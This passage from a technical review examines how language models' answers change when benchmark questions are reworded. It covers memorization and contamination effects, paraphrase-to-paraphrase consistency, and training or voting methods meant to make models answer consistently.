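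The scoring problem can still carry over if a reworded question makes a model phrase its reply differently, because a rigid program may then mark a correct reply as wrong. To guard against this, Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers in mathematics, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer. For factual questions, they had four language models judge each reply and counted a label only if at least three agreed, including both GPT judges. Even so, GPT-4.1 received conflicting labels on 21 percent of TruthfulQA questions, which rigid scoring can't explain.

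It also matters little for PaRTE and ParaNLU, because most of the models tested there are classifiers, and GPT-3 always answered PaRTE with a plain "yes" or "no".

### Memorized questions

A model that has memorized a benchmark's questions and answers will score too high on the original wording. Its accuracy may fall when the wording changes, even if it treats all new wordings alike.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, looked for such a fall on the two parts of ARC. Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered about 300 questions from each part in the original wording and in one new wording. The models reworded the questions for each other, and the answer options stayed the same.

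| Model answering | Questions | Original wording | New wording | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% | 6 |

The drops are probably not due to chance. If 15 percent of a model's answers had switched between right and wrong, the standard error of a drop would be about 2.2 points. Navarro Carranza suggests that the scores may partly reflect memorization or reliance on surface patterns, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. It included no test of whether the questions were in the training data. Some rewordings also added or left out information, which would lower accuracy with or without memorization. In a smaller number of cases, the new wording turned a wrong answer into a right one, which memorization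 of the original wording doesn't explain.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) studied models with known training data and found that base models they treat as uncontaminated lost about 21 points on HellaSwag when the items were reworded. The rewording had made the questions harder for every model. This contradicts an assumption in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop after rewording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models on MMLU and treated such a drop as a sign of memorization.

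Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract the drop of an uncontaminated model from the drop of the model under study. They checked this method on answers from Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The adjusted drop averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the original test questions and 6.2 points for those that had seen them only once. It was −1.2 points for two models trained on the benchmark's ordinary training questions, so legitimate training on the task did not register as memorization. The ARC experiment has no uncontaminated model for comparison.

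They then applied a similar comparison to 47 public models on four benchmarks. Of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed signs of unusual memorization both on reworded questions and on newly written ones. The largest effect was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Because this comparison uses the median of the 47 models as its baseline, it can't detect memorization that they all share.

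### Comparing new wordings with one another

Researchers can separate memorized wording from sensitivity to wording by comparing only the new wordings with one another. For example, two hypothetical models might attempt 100 problems. The first solves 70 in any wording and can't solve the other 30, but it has memorized the answers to 20 of those in their original wording. The second has memorized nothing. It solves 60 in any wording and has an even chance of being right on each wording of the other 40.

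| | Model with memorized answers | Model sensitive to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on new wordings | 70% | 80% |
| Flip rate, original against one new wording | 20% | 20% |
| P_C between two new wordings | 1 | 0.80 |

Both models have the same flip rate, but only the wording-sensitive model has a lower P_C between new wordings. Memorizing the original wording can't affect this P_C, because neither wording in the pair is the original.

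PaRTE compares new wordings with the originals, so memorization of the originals could contribute to its flip rates. GPT-3 had 67 flips from right to wrong, the direction memorization would favor, and 47 from wrong to right. Even if memorization caused the entire excess of 20, it would leave 94 of the 114 flips unexplained. BERT had slightly more flips from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

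ParaNLU avoids this issue by calculating P_C only from new paraphrases. Its defeasible problems also come from a dataset published after RoBERTa, and Srikanth and colleagues kept them out of the model's task training. RoBERTa's inconsistency on these problems must therefore have another cause.

Faghih and colleagues include the original as one of about nine wordings per problem, so memorization can affect their figures, though not by much. On GSM8K, the largest Qwen-3 model was about 6 points less accurate on the new wordings than on the original. Even if this entire loss came from problems where the model recalled the answer to the original and failed every new wording, those problems would account for only about an eighth of the disagreement between random pairs of wordings. The original also made little difference in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*,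 where consistency fell almost identically as wordings were added, whether the original came first or last.

Leaving out the original doesn't help if the paraphrases have leaked into the training data too. Xiao and Cheng also examined models trained on the reworded test questions. The adjusted drop for these models was −9.1 points, because they had memorized the new wordings and not the old ones. Only a third set of newly written questions revealed the memorization, with accuracy 33.4 points lower than on the paraphrases after the same kind of adjustment. Since PaRTE and ParaNLU appeared in 2023 and 2024, a recent language model could have memorized both the originals and the paraphrases, which would make it look more consistent than it is.

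One way around this is to use wordings written after a model was trained. *State of What Art?* (2024) did so with instructions people had written for a varied set of language tasks, and found inconsistencies similar to those with machine-written instructions. Like the twelve templates, these paraphrases changed the instruction but not the problem. Running the same check on reworded problems would require new paraphrases for each generation of models.

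## Can robustness to rewording be trained directly?

Training usually rewards a model for right answers, not for answering a question the same way when it is reworded. Several groups have tried to train for this consistency as well, and their results help show how it relates to accuracy. The two are separate targets if training can raise consistency while accuracy barely moves, but they probably share a cause if they rise together. A gain in consistency is only useful if accuracy holds up, because a model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same answer to every question.

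### A penalty for disagreement

Elazar and colleagues continued BERT-base's pretraining with an added loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. The loss is high when BERT completes two patterns for the same fact differently, such as "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on". The obvious penalty would count the pairs with different top answers. But that count changes in jumps, and training works by following the effects of very small changes to the weights. The researchers therefore compared BERT's probabilities for all the candidate answers. If Qₙ and Qₘ are the probability distributions for patterns n and m, the loss for one fact is

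L_c = Σ [D_KL(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D_KL(Qₘ‖Qₙ)],

where the sum covers every pair of patterns and D_KL is the KL divergence. The formula has two terms because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first.

Suppose one pattern gives Showtime 60 percent and ABC 40 percent, and another gives the reverse. The pair then adds 0.16 to the loss. If both patterns gave ABC 90 percent, the pair would add nothing, even though *Homeland* aired on Showtime. Because L_c takes no account of the truth, Elazar and colleagues combined it with BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words, L_MLM:

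L = λL_c + L_MLM.

The weight λ sets how much agreement counts. Training used three relations, choosing the best version used three more, and testing used the other 25.

| Version of BERT-base | Accuracy | Consistency | Facts right in every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Hidden-word loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
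| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Training BERT to predict hidden words in the patterns, together with a consistency loss, raised consistency by 5.8 points and accuracy by 1.8. Predicting hidden words alone raised consistency by 2.7 points, almost half of the gain. Adding the consistency loss raised consistency by another 3.1 points but accuracy by only 0.5, which suggests that consistency and accuracy are largely separate targets. With the consistency loss alone, BERT became much more consistent, but its accuracy was below the 24.4 percent achieved by always giving the most common answer.

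With both losses, the share of facts the model got right in every pattern rose by 5.9 points, so it was not only repeating the same mistakes across patterns. That rise was over three times the rise in its accuracy on the standard pattern, so most of it probably came from facts that BERT could already complete in the standard pattern but not in all the others.

BERT had not seen the patterns for the 25 test relations in this training, but they were still short fill-in statements. The gain did not carry over to the reworded SQuAD questions, the only unfamiliar kind of paraphrase in the experiment.

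### Fewer flips at about the same accuracy

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model strongly favored "yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly favored "no" when asked the paraphrase "Is pleural fluid present?"

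Sadanandan and Behzadan used a similar two-way KL penalty and added a loss for wrong answers to either wording. They trained the model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices had about 0.1 percent as many parameters as the full model. With the KL penalty alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

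With both terms, the flip rate on 158 yes-or-no questions from the MIMIC-CXR collection fell from 14.6 to 4.4 percent (23 flips to 7). Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent (three fewer right answers). PVAP, estimated from these figures, fell from about 0.55 to 0.15. A preference for one label can't explain the result, because always answering "Yes" scored no better than chance. The sample is too small to rule out a real accuracy loss of several points, but higher accuracy didn't cause the drop in flips.

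On 250 questions about X-rays from another collection, PadChest, the flip rate fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent while accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 percent. If PVAP had not changed, that rise in accuracy would have lowered the flip rate only to about 13 percent. The paraphrases for both collections came from the same benchmark, so the PadChest questions test whether the gain extends to new images but not whether it extends to new kinds of rewording.

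### Rewarding similar answers

Accuracy and consistency can differ more when a question has many good answers. Two bank customers who use different words to ask how to close a savings account might get different instructions that are both correct. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) addresses this problem in systems that look up passages before they answer.

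During training, the model answers each of several paraphrases of a question several times. Each answer is rewarded for the words and short phrases it shares with answers to the other paraphrases, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward also includes a score for matching the correct answer when answers are short, but not when they are long. The paper reports that consistency rose substantially for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B while accuracy stayed the same or improved, even without correct answers to learn from. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the paraphrases for all six question sets, so the main experiments don't test rewordings from an unfamiliar source.

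In such a system, some of the inconsistency comes from the search. For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the passages retrieved for two wordings of a question overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.33. Before training, a judge model rated the consistency of Llama's answers at 77.8 percent when each wording had its own retrieved passages and 88.5 percent when all wordings shared the same ones.

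### Writing a paraphrase before answering

Choi trained small language models on RoParQ, his multiple-choice benchmark, to paraphrase the question as part of the answer. He prompted the models to restate the question and check that the same option was still correct. The models then wrote a paraphrase, an answer and a short justification. For mathematics, the reasoning came before the answer.

The table compares each model, before and after this training, with a larger untuned model from the same family. A smaller spread across the three wordings means more consistent answers.

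| Small model | Subject | Accuracy | Spread | Spread of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 10.7 (70B) |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 11.5 (24B) |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 11.4 (30B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 | 11.6 (70B) |
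| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 | 9.2 (24B) |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 | 6.1 (30B) |

Accuracy and consistency improved together in four of the six cases. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Neither case is good evidence that accuracy and consistency are separate targets. Choi chose questions that Llama answered inconsistently, so almost any change to the model should reduce its spread across wordings. Mistral's accuracy moved closer to 50 percent, where answers can differ more between wordings.

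The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from training. Choi gave the tuned models the prompt that asks for a paraphrase but gave the untuned models an ordinary prompt. Testing the untuned models with the paraphrase prompt would have separated the effect of training from that of the prompt.

Choi concludes that the tuned small models became about as consistent as much larger models. But on general knowledge, all three remained less consistent than their larger counterparts, with Llama and Mistral closing about half the gap. In mathematics, only Qwen3-4B beat its larger counterpart, and it had already done so before training. The same two language models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so it is unknown whether the gains extend to other kinds of rewording.

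### Training on rewordings that cause errors

Ordinary paraphrases may teach a model little if it already answers most of them correctly. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a generator to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead a model to answer it wrongly. The generator began as Qwen2.5-3B, and a second copy of that model answered the questions. These were short factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset, all of which the answering model had got right in their original wording.

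In the first stage of training, the generator earned a reward for rewordings that preserved the question's meaning and differed from its other rewordings of that question. In the second stage, it earned a reward only if the answering model also got the reworded question wrong. DeepSeek-V3 judged both meaning and answers, and the reward was zero if the meaning changed.

One rewording per question from the finished generator turned 40 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on SimpleQuestions wrong, and 10 percent of GPT-5's. Because the rewordings were adversarial, these rates don't estimate the effect of ordinary ones.

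Yu and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune a different model, Qwen3-8B, on the generator's rewordings and the correct answers. For the test, four generators each reworded every SimpleQuestions test question eight times, and the researchers kept the rewordings that preserved the meaning:

| Source of test rewordings | Average accuracy | Right in every rewording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
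| Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% → 26.7% | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of questions that the model got right in some rewordings and wrong in others. It fell from 30–36 percent to 17–19 percent. The modest rise in accuracy can't explain this drop, because accuracy stayed below 50 percent, and in that range higher accuracy leaves more room for conflicting answers.

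This is also the best evidence that a gain can extend to unfamiliar paraphrases. The improvement was about as large on rewordings from the other three generators as on those from Hallucination-R1. It was smaller on PopQA, another set of factual questions, where the share of questions answered correctly in every rewording rose by 3 to 5 points with each generator. However, all the rewordings were machine-written, and all the questions were short and factual.

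The difficult rewordings may not have caused the improvement. Yu and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, did not fine-tune a comparison model on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases. Either might have helped as much, for instance by teaching the model the typical answer to each type of question. A model that has learned to answer "English" to every question about a film's language will give the same answer however the question is worded.

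### Using paraphrases without training

Faghih and colleagues tested a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of a question, consider them together with the original, and give a single answer. Writing the paraphrases in a separate step made no meaningful difference in early tests. The table shows the results on a subset of SimpleQA, where models can decline to answer:

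| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
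| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers, which Faghih and colleagues interpret as better use of knowledge the models already had. But five of the six also gave many more wrong answers, because they declined fewer questions. The sixth, GPT-4.1, had almost no increase in wrong answers. The seventh model, GPT-4o, declined more questions and gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers.

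The experiment measures accuracy only on the original questions, so it doesn't show whether the method makes answers more consistent or works on unfamiliar rewordings. The paper also doesn't report how much extra computation the method requires. For short factual questions, the paraphrases would probably be much longer than the answer.

### When a majority vote helps

Another option is to answer each paraphrase separately and take the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues report the accuracy of this majority vote on their main test sets, which GPT-4.1-mini reworded, but they did not try it with self-written paraphrases. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the vote was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models. On SimpleQA, it was less accurate for 11 of the 13, and only GPT-4.1 gained.

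The difference follows from how often a model is right on each question. If it gets three of five wordings right, a randomly chosen wording gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, but a vote over all five always does. If it gets two of five right and the three wrong answers match, voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 40 percent to zero. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Most models answer a typical GSM8K problem correctly in most wordings, but they do so for few SimpleQA questions.

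The right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, it wins when there are two right answers and three different wrong ones. Faghih and colleagues counted all wrong answers to a SimpleQA question as one label, so a vote over the actual answers might have done somewhat better.

Even on GSM8K, the vote beat the original wording for only one or two of the 13 models, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. Voting mainly helps people whose own wording works less well than the benchmark's. A vote over nine wordings also requires writing eight paraphrases and generating nine answers. For a model that reasons at length before each answer, this would take about nine times the compute.

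A majority vote can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, whatever the wording, and its answers to different wordings are independent. Two single answers agree 68 percent of the time, while two votes, each taken over five separate wordings, agree 89 percent. But voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 6 percent, so the model is more consistent mainly because it gives the same wrong answer more often.
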